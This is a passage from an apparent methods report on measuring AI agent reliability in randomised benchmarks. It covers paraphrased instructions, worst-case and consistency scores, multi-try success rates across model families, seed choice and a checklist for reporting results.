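A software bug also gave a measure of noise by running the original condition a second time under another name. Success was 83.6% instead of 85.6%, although nothing had changed. The intervals don't include this variation between identical runs, so a difference of two points would mean little here.

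In an earlier version of the paraphrase test, the program drew one of four instructions for each episode. One of the four was the original, so about a quarter of the episodes didn't test a paraphrase.

| Instructions in the test | Success | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 85.6% | – |
| Original or one of three paraphrases, drawn at random | 58.4% | 27.2 |
| The same draws, without the episodes that used the original | 49.5% | 35.1 |
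| Paraphrases only | 47.6% | 38.0 |

The random draw understated the loss by more than a quarter. The same could happen in LLF-Bench if a developer had tuned an agent on one of its templates. The average would then understate the loss by about a quarter with a pool of 4 templates, and by about a twentieth with 20.

The loss also depends on how often the program draws an instruction. Drawing one of the four at every step instead of once per episode reduced the loss from 27.2 to 19.2 points, because an unfavourable draw then affected only one step.

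One of the researchers judged that about a third of the paraphrases in the study changed the task. On episodes with the remaining paraphrases, the loss was still 35.7 points, so the faulty paraphrases explain little of it.

### Mean, worst case, spread and success on every variant

Agents with the same average score can have very different weaknesses. For example, three agents might each face many mazes in the same five wordings. Agent A fails at random in a fifth of its runs. Agent B fails every run with one of the wordings and succeeds in every other run. Agent C always fails in the same fifth of the mazes, whatever the wording. The table gives their true success rates in percent, and the spread is the standard deviation between wordings in percentage points.

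| Agent | Mean | Worst wording | Worst maze | Spread over wordings | Mazes solved in all five wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 33 |
| B | 80 | 0 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| C | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

The mean score is enough if failures do little harm and each wording appears about as often in the test as in real use. Someone who can't control how users phrase their requests should also look at the score on the worst wording. Success on every variant matters most when nobody will check the agent's work.

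Worst-case scores need many runs. If all five wordings were equally good and each had 20 runs, the lowest of the five averages would still be about 9 points below the true success rate, because one wording would do worst by chance. With 20 wordings, it would be about 15 points below. Chance would also produce a spread of about 8 points between the wordings. To correct the spread, an evaluator can subtract σ²(run)/n from the variance between the averages, where n is the number of runs per wording.

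*Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) scores a game-playing program by its lowest result over several random levels. This prevents a lucky level from inflating the score and lets the search abandon a poor program early. The minimum suits choosing a program that has to work everywhere, but it tends to fall as the evaluator adds levels, so benchmark scores aren't comparable between agents tested on different numbers of levels.

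A small spread in scores across wordings can also mean that the agent ignores the instruction. On one set of tasks, paraphrasing the instructions lowered the score of a stronger version of OpenVLA by only 1.6 points. But when Li and colleagues gave it the instruction for a different task, it still did the original task in 96.4% of episodes.

Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately from success. For each task, they calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and then average over tasks. An agent that always gets the same result on a given task scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0. If each combination of maze and wording counts as a task, agents B and C score 1 and agent A scores 0.36. With few runs the measure is too high, because an agent can succeed every time by luck. With five runs per task, agent A would score about 0.49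 on average.

### The gap in Humanity's First Exam

Current models can score very high on average and still be inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that are easy for most people, grouped into 136 families of one original and three variants. The variants rename things, reorder clauses or change details of an image, which may change the answer but not the reasoning required.

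Each model answered every question six times. If it was right c times, the estimated chance that four tries would all succeed is the share of all groups of four answers that contain no mistake:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of the c correct answers. One mistake in six tries gives 5/15, or 33%, even though single-try accuracy is 83%. Multiplying the results for all four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 tries succeed. The table shows averages for five of the 18 models, in percent.

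| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 60.9 | 25.6 |

The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but averaged 85.8% when all 16 tries had to succeed. The drop would be much larger if tries failed independently, and Gemini 4 Carbon, at its single-try accuracy, would then have only a 49% chance of 16 successes in a row. For most models in the table, asking four related questions instead of one lowered the score far more than repeating the same question did.

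Failures within a family were almost independent. Gemini 4 Carbon succeeded in all four tries at 93.8% of questions. If the four questions in a family were unrelated, that rate would give a perfect result in 77.4% of families, close to the actual 80.5%. An evaluator who tests only one version from each family will therefore miss many failures.

The researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong at least once, so these figures don't measure reliability on easy questions in general. Some variants are also harder than others. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. There were 78 failed tries on that variant and 11 on the other three questions combined. The gap therefore reflects both wording and differences between instances.

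### Fixed or fresh seeds

Using the same published seeds for every agent makes scores comparable and lets other researchers repeat the test, but it also lets developers tune their agents to those seeds. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a case in which a known seed made a supposedly random bandit predictable and inflated the score.

Tuning can raise a score without anyone cheating. Suppose a developer runs 20 equally good versions of a harness on the same 100 episodes and reports the best score. With the run-to-run standard deviation of 0.35, luck adds about 6.5 points to the reported score on average. Rerunning the best version on the same seeds would remove this luck, but not any advantage from suiting those particular mazes, which only new seeds would reveal.

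Scores from fixed and fresh seeds also measure different things. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of work by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the benchmark's own questions) from generalised accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Uncertainty intervals for generalised accuracy are wider because they account for the choice of questions, so two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

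The published intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0 reflect only the variation between repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. They did not overlap for 4 of 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. When Messing reanalysed the results and allowed for differences between tasks and harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

Using fresh seeds for every agent avoids tuning but loses the benefit of pairing. In the maze example, detecting a true difference of 10 points with 80% probability takes about 190 shared draws, or 350 separate draws for each agent. Detecting a 3-point difference takes over 2,100 shared draws. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and warned that reported gains of 2 to 3 points may be noise.

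*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends seeded randomisation to combine variety with reproducibility, but the evaluator still has to decide when to change the seeds. A reasonable compromise is to publish one set for development and use a new secret set, shared by all agents, for each round of testing. CostBench more simply repeats its whole evaluation with three global seeds. This shows whether the result depends heavily on one draw, though three seeds are too few to measure the variation well.

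Scores from different rounds still aren't directly comparable, because the new mazes may be harder. The evaluator can rerun an old agent on the new seeds and compare other agents with it. An agent based on an open-weight model is the safest choice, because companies withdraw commercial models. For instance, Humanity's First Exam used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help select variants, but the model was no longer available when the final evaluation began.

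### What to report

A report on a randomised benchmark should include:

- What changes, how many wordings and instances the software can draw from, and whether it draws at each reset or at each step.
- The numbers of instances, wordings and repeats, and whether the design was crossed. For a measure such as the learning slope, the report should count series of episodes instead of single episodes.
- Which seeds and wordings the developers had access to, and how many versions of the agent they tried. If the test includes the original wording, its results should appear separately.
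- The settings that affect difficulty. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) recommends keeping the available actions, the observations, the rewards and the episode length the same for all agents, and using at least five training runs for agents that train on the benchmark.
- Whether the evaluator cleared the agent's memory between runs. An agent that remembers the first wording of a maze may solve the second without reading it.
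- The average score with an interval, and what the interval covers: repeated runs, new instances, new wordings or new tasks.
- Scores for each wording and each difficulty level, and for comparisons between agents, the paired difference with its own interval.
- Success on all variants, with the number of variants and repeats, because this score falls as either number rises.
- Failures without an answer, such as refusals and software errors. In Humanity's First Exam, refusals lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score for whole families from 67.4% to 63.0%.
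- The seeds, software version and episode logs, published after the test if the seeds had to stay secret.
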